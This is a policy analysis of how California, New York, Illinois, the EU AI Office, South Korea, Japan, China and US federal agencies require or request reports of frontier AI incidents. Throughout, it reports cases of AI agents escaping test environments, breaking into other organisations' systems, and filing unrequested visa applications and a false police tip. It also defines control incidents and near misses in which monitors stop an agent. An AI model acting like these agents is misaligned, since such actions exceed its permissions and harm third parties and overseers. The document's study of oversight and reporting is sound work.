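No state was required to produce an annual incident report by December 2026. California's first is due from 1 January 2027, and the New York and Illinois reporting duties had not yet begun. Because individual incident reports are confidential, the public had no legal right to find out whether California had received any. A low number in the first annual report could result from the narrow definition of a reportable incident as much as from a lack of serious incidents.

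Few companies train models above the 10²⁶ threshold, so incident reports are hard to anonymize. If California reported one incident involving deception during internal use, specialists could probably guess which company was responsible, especially if the press had already covered the event. The office could protect the company by leaving out details, but other developers would then learn little about how to prevent a similar failure.

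None of the laws names a safety institute as a recipient. State officials may send incident reports to CAISSI, but they may instead send them to an intelligence agency or keep them. Arnold and Llerena argue that withholding the information wastes most of its value, since the company has already borne most of the cost of producing it.

Reports could also go directly to a federal body. Each law lets state officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the federal document instead. California does not require the designated document to mandate any report to the state, while New York requires a copy of whatever the developer sends to federal authorities. Illinois can designate only a federal document that also requires independent audits.

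This arrangement could give voluntary federal guidance some legal force. Once a developer declares that it will follow a designated document, failing to do so violates state law. If federal guidance included a request for developers to report incidents to CAISI, and California designated that guidance, the state attorney general could enforce the reporting. But the developer would have to choose this option, and could later withdraw its declaration and return to the state's own rules.

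### Narrow and wide reporting duties

An earlier version of New York's reporting duty was wider than the present one. According to the National Law Review, the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 covered the theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model. OpenAI's failure to contain its agents in July fits the category of critical control failures much better than it fits anything in the final law, although the company could still have disputed whether the failure was critical.

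Hochul objected that the bill would create broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection has some force, because a company needs to know in advance what it must report, particularly if it has three days to do so and faces a fine for getting it wrong. The amendments of March 2026 replaced the bill's list of incidents with California's definition. That definition has the advantage of being narrower, but it is not very specific either, as the arguments over "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased" risk show.

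A better argument for a narrow duty is that a broad one would create extra work and false alarms. OpenAI searched billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face breach. If a law required a report whenever an agent exceeded its permissions, and this happened in one run in a million, a search of two billion runs would produce 2,000 reports. Most would probably describe trivial events, such as an agent opening a file it did not need. An emergency office that mainly prepares for fires and earthquakes would have trouble finding the few that mattered, and the company's engineers would spend time on paperwork instead of fixing the problem.

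States have limited capacity to analyse even a small number of technical reports. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that states often lack the resources and expertise to deal with threats to national security. New York and Illinois partly address this by charging large developers for the cost of administering their laws, while California's SB 53 does not. Even with money to hire analysts, the three states would still be competing with one another, the federal government and the companies for a small number of qualified people.

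Concern about trade secrets, which also arises with internal use, is a good reason to protect detailed reports but a weak reason to exempt incidents from reporting altogether. The current laws require only a date, a short description and an explanation of why the event qualifies, and they keep that information out of public records.

Arnold and Llerena would make the reporting duty broader where reporting takes less work. Brief notices could cover many kinds of incident, while incidents that meet the stricter definition could require fuller disclosure. They would require notices of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report but not necessary, and model theft would count even if it harmed nobody.

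Under their test, a company has to guess what the government already knows in order to decide whether an event is likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. An engineer who has seen agents cheat many times may not be surprised by another case, though officials would be. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to refine the categories. Regulators could solve this problem by using that power to list concrete events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test.

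To keep the work manageable, they suggest that companies send a simple notice first and a fuller account after dealing with the incident. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, in combined and anonymous form. Periodic reports would greatly reduce the burden in the example of 2,000 cases, since a developer could group similar events and describe each group once. But officials could not question the company behind an anonymous report or check whether two such reports describe the same event, so anonymity probably suits minor incidents better than serious ones.

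An institute would still learn little from a wider class of reportable incidents if the reports stayed as short as they are now. After the Hugging Face breach, outside experts wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. SB 53 requires none of this. A developer may file an amended report when it learns more, but does not have to, and the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand further details. Arnold and Llerena therefore propose investigative powers as well as the wider reporting duty.

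### Who can change the rules

California's agencies have little room to widen the reporting duty. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law covers, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The law does not require the department to review the definition of "critical safety incident", which determines what those companies must report. The department's recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them. The Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations to designate federal standards, but the law does not authorise it to add new kinds of incident.

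New York has more flexibility because the RAISE Act lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that this office, rather than the attorney general, will receive developers' reports. The office could use its rules to clarify what counts as a deceptive technique or a material increase in risk, but it would have a weaker legal basis for requiring reports of events that the statute clearly excludes. Both the office and the Illinois agency must include any recommended changes to the law in their annual reports. Those recommendations are not due until 2028 and 2029, and they will be based largely on the incidents that companies have decided they must report.

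## Legal powers to demand information in the European Union and Asia

Unlike the three American state laws, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report incidents directly to a safety institute, the AI Office, which is also the regulator. The office can also question developers that have not reported any incidents.

### Two lines of incident reporting

The AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents, which apply to different companies. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The law presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although this threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The threshold is a tenth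 of the one in the American state laws.

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. These systems serve sensitive purposes such as recruitment, policing and migration control, or are parts of regulated products such as medical devices.

| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
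| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The national authority where the incident happened, or the AI Office for systems it supervises itself |
| Deadline in the Act | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Start date | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |

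The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, changed the Article 73 dates in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the need for changes to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives December 2027 as the start date for obligations on systems used in areas such as employment, and August 2028 for those on systems built into regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still shows 2 August 2026 for the reporting duty itself. The later dates probably apply in practice, because the duty covers only high-risk systems and the obligations on those systems have not begun.

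The Omnibus also moved some Article 73 reports to the AI Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office now supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool based on its own model, it would report a serious incident to the AI Office. A German company selling a similar tool based on the same model would report to a German authority, and the AI Office would depend on that authority or OpenAI to learn of the incident.

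Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with Article 55, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, and the definition does not require proof that the model deceived its developer. A break-in at another company's servers does not clearly fit any of the four unless it does serious damage.

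### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, replaces the vague deadline "without undue delay" with fixed periods for the companies that sign. Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter covers serious incidents throughout a model's life. It calls on signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and for businesses that build on the model to report problems. These methods would have missed most of the incidents that developers found in their own test records in 2026.

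The deadline for the first report depends on what the model led to, or probably led to:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

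The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The first report gives the dates of the incident, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. Later reports add a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, which can include data on near misses. California requires far less, only a short description.

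Suppose an AI agent breaks into a European hospital's computers on 10 January 2027 and copies files, but causes no injury or disruption to care. The agent's developer, which signed the Code, learns of the breach in March.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The agent breaks in | No period has started |
| 3 March | The developer finds that its model was involved | The five-day period starts |
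| 8 March | Last day for the first report | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 5 April | First update | At least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved |
| 3 May | Second update | The same |
| 14 May | The developer and hospital resolve the incident | The 60-day period starts |
| 13 July | Last day for the final report | 60 days after resolution |

The AI Office could receive its first report 57 days after the break-in even though the company met every deadline, because 52 of those days passed before the company noticed. The Code would do more to shorten delays after discovery. In the Medicare case, OpenAI reported the breach about four weeks after finding it. If the victim had been a European agency and the Code's reporting period had started at discovery, the first report would have been due within five days. OpenAI could have sent it before finishing its checks,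 since signatories may state which facts they do not yet know.

Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

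A company that does not sign the Code still has to report serious incidents under Article 55, and it has to show the Commission that its own method of complying is adequate. It has no fixed number of days in which to report, whereas signatories accept a stricter timetable in exchange for what EU Reporter describes as a lighter burden and more legal certainty. Because the Code is voluntary, the Commission would have to base any fine for a late report on the Act, with the Code's deadlines as evidence of what "undue delay" means.

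### Powers that do not depend on an incident

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can demand information from a provider without waiting for a report. The power covers the documents that the provider must keep under the Act and any other information the Commission needs to assess whether the provider is complying. This could include usage data or records of internal tests, but only if they bear on compliance. The office would probably need another route to get data for general research, such as a study of how Europeans use chatbots.

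The scientific panel, made up of 60 independent experts who advise the office, can also ask the Commission, giving reasons, to request information from a provider that the panel needs for its own work. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

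An alert can lead to an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model if the company's answers are not enough to assess compliance or if the office wants to investigate systemic risks. The office can investigate systemic risks without suspecting that the company has broken the law. It must first consult a board of national representatives, and it can use its own staff or outside experts for the evaluation.

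The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, says the access can include the weights, the source code, the servers that run the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company stop logging what the testers do, so that the company does not learn the test questions. On paper, these powers go well beyond what is publicly known about any safety institute's voluntary agreements.

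In May 2026, the European Commission could not yet order developers to give it access to their models. It had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the Mythos model without getting access. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. UK AISI had already tested Mythos by agreement. The Commission has been able to order access since August, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

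### From a question to a fine

If the AI Office wants to know how many of a developer's agents escaped their test environments in the past year, it may begin with an informal talk, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. The Commission says it prefers to try technical dialogues with companies first, and it plans to keep using them.

If discussions are not enough, the Commission sends a formal request. Article 91 requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline, and specify the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The company can ask for more time if it gives good reasons before the deadline. Its lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

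Suppose the company answers that three agents escaped, and the office later obtains records of nine. The Commission can open proceedings under Article 101, which lets it fine providers of general-purpose models. It sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The company can see the evidence against it, though the Commission may remove trade secrets or show some documents only to the company's outside lawyers and experts.

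The Commission can fine a company that deliberately or negligently gives it a false answer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million in California for failing to report an incident. The same European limit applies if the company ignores the request, refuses access for an evaluation or breaks its duties under Article 55. The Commission has five years to act, and each new request for information restarts that period, ordinarily up to a total of ten years.

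The threat of a fine discourages false answers, but it can't make the company report what it doesn't know. If the company had never searched its records, it could truthfully answer that it knew of three escapes. The office would learn more by asking how many test runs had a route to the internet, how many of those the company had searched, and how it had searched them. Anthropic could answer such questions in July only because it had just reviewed its test runs.

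If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and there is initial evidence that a company has broken the Act, it can order interim measures even before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the European market.

### What the Commission has asked since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers within a month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and describes two groups. In the first, the Commission asked an undisclosed number of companies about the security of their models, their use of outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. In the second, it contacted more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training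 data. If Mondaq is right, the widely reported figure of 30 mostly reflects requests about copyright rather than safety.

Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that a Commission spokesman would not name the recipients but said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks. By then, OpenAI had notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach.

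In October the AI Office wrote to the two companies about the incidents (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). It had found their voluntary answers insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Hardwareluxx adds that the letters' legal form was not public, and distinguishes simple requests from requests by formal decision, which carry different penalties. Mondaq applies this distinction to AI systems under the office's supervision, but Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, says only that the provider "shall supply the information requested". The difference would matter if either company refused to answer.

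The office sent both companies more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, explained why to four Portuguese journalists (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She confirmed that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but said the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

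DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the new questions covered how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Commitment 9 already calls for the first report to include the model, the harm and the company's response, so either the reports lacked detail or the companies had not reported some incidents. The companies may have thought that those incidents did not qualify, or may not have known about them.

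The Commission could next open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, according to anonymous sources quoted by Bloomberg and relayed in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had sent only requests for information and was still assessing the answers. It had not established any breach of the Act.

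### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The Commission's position may be weak because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases, and Hardwareluxx reports that experts think it does not.

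A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they begin to apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The testing exemption gives this argument some support because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent on the open internet is operating in those conditions even if its developer did not intend it. However, the Act's rules on real-world testing seem to be written for tests that a company has planned, so they are hard to apply to an accidental escape.

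The Commission may not need to win that argument. Newsit's account of the Bloomberg report mentions another theory, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If a provider already has a systemic-risk model on the market, the Commission could also ask what the test revealed about that model or about the company's general safety procedures. That would be much easier if the tested and released models were closely related.

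The dispute affects information as well as fines. Article 91 lets the Commission demand information it needs to assess compliance, so a company could argue that it did not have to answer questions about an internal test if the Act did not apply to that test. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered so far, which leaves the legal question open. If a court adopted the narrow reading, the AI Office would lose its strongest claim to information on internal testing, where several of the most serious incidents of 2026 began.

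### What the office may still not learn

No rule requires an independent investigation after a serious incident. Under Commitment 9, the company analyses the root cause itself, and the AI Office can then ask questions or test the model, using outside experts if it chooses. Article 91 lets the Commission demand information only from providers of general-purpose models. It does not cover a victim such as Hugging Face, which may hold important evidence, or an independent evaluator whose test goes wrong. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen mentioned such evaluators among the sources of the year's incidents when she spoke to the scientific panel in October.

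A victim can volunteer its evidence, but under the July regulation, anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for its proceedings agrees that the accused company may get access to them. The Commission can remove business secrets or restrict a document to the company's outside lawyers. A victim that plans to sue may still hesitate to hand over its logs.

The AI Act also requires officials to protect confidential information, and neither the Act nor the Code makes incident reports public. This confidentiality makes companies more willing to describe weaknesses, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a report was complete. The public learned of the gaps only because Virkkunen said in November that the reports had them.

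The office also needs people to read what it receives. More than ten weeks after the first requests, Virkkunen said it was still analysing the replies. That may reflect careful work on long documents rather than a shortage of staff, but the workload will grow with further requests, regular updates on open incidents and eventually some Article 73 reports. The panel and outside experts can help. However, the Commission has to consider whether an expert had contracts with any provider in the past 12 months. This could raise doubts about many experienced evaluators, because developers are their main clients.

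Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Newsit reports that formal investigations could increase tension with the United States. This political pressure could affect how readily the Commission moves from requesting information to imposing fines, but it does not change what the Commission may demand.

### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea comes closest to the European model. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A decree sets the computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents and send officials to inspect the company. The maximum fine for ignoring an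 order to correct a violation is 30 million won (about $20,000), a very small amount for a large developer. The Act also provides a legal basis for the country's AI Safety Institute, but the information goes to the ministry, which decides what to share.

Japan relies on companies to cooperate. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 directs the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and to give companies guidance and advice based on what it finds. Companies have a general duty to cooperate with government policy, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing to answer. It also gives the Japan AI Safety Institute no power to demand information, so the institute is in much the same position as UK AISI.

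China gives officials broad powers over AI services offered to the public but spreads those powers among several authorities. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider under inspection must explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithms work, and must supply technical support and data. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so they give officials no clear power to demand information about purely internal use.

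Cyber incidents fall under separate Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025. Most network operators have four hours to report a sufficiently serious incident on their networks to the provincial cyberspace authority, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report to their own supervisors and the police. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese company, the authorities could hear from the victim within hours, even if the developer had noticed nothing. But the victim might not know that an AI agent was responsible. The rules also do not require anyone to tell the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network of research bodies that represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes.

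## Incident reporting to the United States federal government

No federal law requires developers to send the US government incident reports like those the EU AI Office receives. For just under fifteen months, the government could demand the results of developers' safety tests, but it gave up that power in January 2025. In October 2026, federal agencies published voluntary guidance on reporting incidents, a week after White House officials declared that reporting was compulsory.

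### The duty to report test results, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about their work on powerful models, who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to expose its weaknesses. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly genetic sequences, according to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper by Noam Kolt and nine co-authors. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government question companies about industries important to national defence and makes wilful refusal a crime.

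In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun to use this power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which mainly runs export controls, surveyed companies confidentially. In September it proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, a company would tell the bureau whether it planned in the next six months to train a model above the threshold or acquire a very large computing cluster. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Officials would therefore have known about a model before its training began.

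Neither the order nor the proposed rule required companies to report incidents as they happened. The bureau could have asked about past failures, because the proposal let it ask about a model's safety and reliability in general. But a company whose AI agent escaped would not have had to report it unless the bureau asked.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule. Three days later he signed another order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, directing his advisers on science, national security and AI to review everything agencies had done under the old one. OpenAI and Anthropic still had voluntary testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not sign theirs until May 2026, so for more than a year they had neither a duty under the order nor an agreement with the institute. A future president could revive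 the duty without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

### A proposal for confidential reporting

In their 2024 paper, Kolt and colleagues designed a scheme that could operate with or without a legal duty. Developers would report to the government and also, in less detail, to one another and to independent experts. The proposal sorts information by how commercially sensitive it is:

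| Information | Examples from cybersecurity | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training datasets, and the data centres used for training | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Cases in which a model broke into a network, and results of safety tests | Government, participating developers and independent experts |
| Safeguards | Security standards and screening of staff | Government, participating developers and independent experts |

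An incident report to competitors would describe what went wrong but not the model's design or training data. It could also omit the developer's name, though government recipients would normally be given the name. Reportable incidents would include near misses as well as actual harm.

Only developers that contribute information would receive any from the others. Suppose that five companies each have one incident to report, and that, in hypothetical points, a company gains 2 from reading another company's report and loses 3 in staff time and reputation from writing its own. If all five report, each gains 4 × 2 − 3 = 5. But if everyone can read the reports, a company that stays silent while the others report gains 8, so each has a reason to stay silent, and if they all do, nobody gains anything. If silent companies receive nothing, a company gains 5 by reporting when the others do, and 0 by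 staying silent.

However, a company could file one trivial report and still read the others' reports, because the rule rewards any contribution, even if the company withholds the incident that others most need to know about. Government officials would have to judge whether a company was taking part in good faith, and they would need evidence from outside its reports to do so.

Kolt and colleagues considered the US AI Safety Institute a key recipient of reports, along with other agencies. They wanted recipients to be able to keep secrets, understand the reports, act on them and remain independent, and suggested that specialist agencies might be better placed to receive information on cyberattacks or biology. Two of the co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Kolt worked on the paper there, so the proposal partly reflects a developer's view of what developers would accept. However, it includes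 a mandatory version with penalties for false reports.

Such a scheme might have helped in the 2026 cases. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Anthropic searched its own records only after the Hugging Face attack became public in July. A confidential warning in June could have prompted Anthropic to search a month earlier, but only if OpenAI had recognised that its observation was worth sharing.

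### What the October 2026 guidance covers

The federal government's most detailed request for incident reports is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, published on 16 October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. CAISSI wrote it with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though companies that use such agents may also follow it.

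The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. The limits may be implicit, so an agent can cause an incident by doing something nobody explicitly prohibited. A control near miss is an event that did not cause an incident but was about to, or foreseeably could have, according to the National Law Review.

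An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the actions of a model in which someone has planted a hidden fault. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's network on its own initiative.

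These invented examples show where the boundaries fall:

| Event | Probable class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer asks an agent to repair a program in a closed test. The agent finds a badly configured internet connection and uses it to ask strangers for help. | Control incident | Nobody told it to contact outsiders, and the test was meant to be closed. |
| The agent finds the same connection and prepares a message, but a monitor stops it before it sends anything. | Control near miss | The agent was about to break the limit. |
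| An agent reads a web page containing a criminal's hidden instructions and sends its user's files to the criminal. | Cybersecurity incident, but not a control incident | An adversary directed the action. |

An outsider who received an unexpected message from an agent could have trouble telling the first case from the last. The operator can distinguish them only with a record of what the agent read and did. The guidance therefore recommends that operators preserve the model's weights and intermediate versions, the test environment, network logs and records of any actions the controls blocked, as far as an investigation needs them. Records of blocked actions are especially useful for investigating near misses, because those attempts may leave no other trace.

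Operators should also keep time-stamped logs that are hard to tamper with and detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's steps, tool use and written reasoning. People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them, because one from the same family might share the fault under investigation. The National Law Review warns that, before an incident happens, companies may need to reconcile these practices with their privacy duties and data-deletion schedules. Otherwise they could delete the evidence, or keep personal data they should have deleted.

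The operator should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including third parties other than its final target, and give their response teams timelines and transcripts. It should also file any legally required reports, including those to CISA and the police. It can then voluntarily send information on control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's center. These voluntary reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, rather than only on the damage to computers.

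Such reports would give CAISSI much more information than the state laws require companies to give state officials. They would also cover a far wider range of events. Anthropic's visa applications and false police tip would probably count as control incidents, although neither clearly meets the states' definition of a critical safety incident. But the reports are voluntary, so a developer that chooses not to send one breaks no rule.

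The guidance covers only some of the incidents that a safety institute might want to study. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, proposed two broad categories: attacks on AI systems, and harm from their misuse or malfunction. Control incidents are a subset of malfunctions. The October definition excludes cases where a criminal persuades a model to help with a bioweapon, or where a chatbot encourages a user's delusions while working as its operator intended. It is broader than the slides' definition in another respect, because a control incident does not have to cause harm.

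### Whether disclosure is optional

Officials had made a much firmer demand a week before the guidance came out. Trump had announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official.

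On 9 October the four responded to Anthropic's visa and police incidents in a statement that *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published in full. The four wrote that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, and that this process "is not optional". They also expected companies to cooperate with law enforcement.

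The statement cites no statute, regulation or executive order as a legal basis. It refers instead to the government's responsibility to protect its systems and citizens, and to a memorandum of understanding with the developers, apparently the White House Accord of September, which companies signed voluntarily. A task force can impose a legal duty on private companies only by using a power that Congress has granted, such as the one Biden used in 2023. The statement also does not define an incident, and Curi and colleagues noted that it did not make clear what penalties a company would face if it failed to report one.

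Officials can still put pressure on developers. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported that Clayton told CNBC the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could act against a developer that publicly promised to report every incident and then hid one. The accord is a weak basis for such a case because its published commitments concern controls, audits and meetings rather than incident reports. Kupor pointed to existing product liability and corporate responsibility laws, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Those laws could help hold a company responsible for harm, but they do not create a general duty to report it to the government.

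MeriTalk reported that on 17 October, eight days after the statement, Clayton cited the visa case as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting. The Force would have had little need to consider this if the statement had already created an enforceable duty.

### The reporting process under design

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force assigned Michael to design the reporting process. The White House wants "early warnings and systemized notifications" of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to CNA. A jailbreak, in which a user gets round a model's safeguards, would not usually be a control incident because a person causes it deliberately. Michael's process may therefore need a broader definition than the one in the guidance published on 16 October.

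President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that one of its three subjects is "model control and accountability". The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

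The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations. That period ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement, or on 12 February if counted, as Stan does, from the adoption of the charter on 15 October. The charter, as described in N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, allows the White House chief of staff to extend the Force's work or move its functions to another agency. The recommendations would not bind companies until an agency or Congress acted on them.

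In November the Justice Department announced its own task force on super intelligence. A memorandum of 13 October had directed it to coordinate investigations and lawsuits, act as the department's contact with the Force, and write guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge companies' compliance measures. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's practical effect as uncertain. The task force's guidance could affect incident reporting if it specifies how much credit prosecutors should give a company that reports early.

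The Force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software vendor, so its claim is weak evidence. Even if the claim is right, the effect would depend on who is protected. Protecting developers would encourage them to report their own failures, while protecting infrastructure operators would mainly encourage reports from the victims of incidents.

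In December, officials and companies discussed how to carry out the accord. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies committed to setting up internal teams and hiring outside auditors by the end of 2026, and planned for an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. These deadlines apply to checks on the companies' models, not to Michael's reporting process.

### NIST's plans and bills in Congress

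NIST is working more slowly on technical guidance for incidents. Its Internal Report 8621 summarises the May workshop of more than 400 participants and sets out what the agency plans to write, according to MeriTalk. NIST may split its main incident response guide in two, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and the other on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that could cause harm. The second part could cover many cases that the October guidance leaves out.

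The agency also plans to examine what technical evidence an AI incident report needs and how companies should keep logs. Workshop participants said that prompts and tool records help investigators but may also contain sensitive information. They also warned that an agent's failure could unfold faster than people could respond. The report sets no deadlines for the new guidance, and NIST guidance does not by itself require companies to report.

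Only Congress can create a lasting federal duty to report incidents. In 2024, members introduced two bills that favoured voluntary reporting. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act would have created a public database of AI security and safety incidents. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would have had NIST consider how voluntary reporting might work. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The American AI Security Act of November 2026 instead requires a government review before a model's release. That review would take place after training and before release, so it would not reveal incidents that happen during training or after release.

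### Mandatory or voluntary reporting

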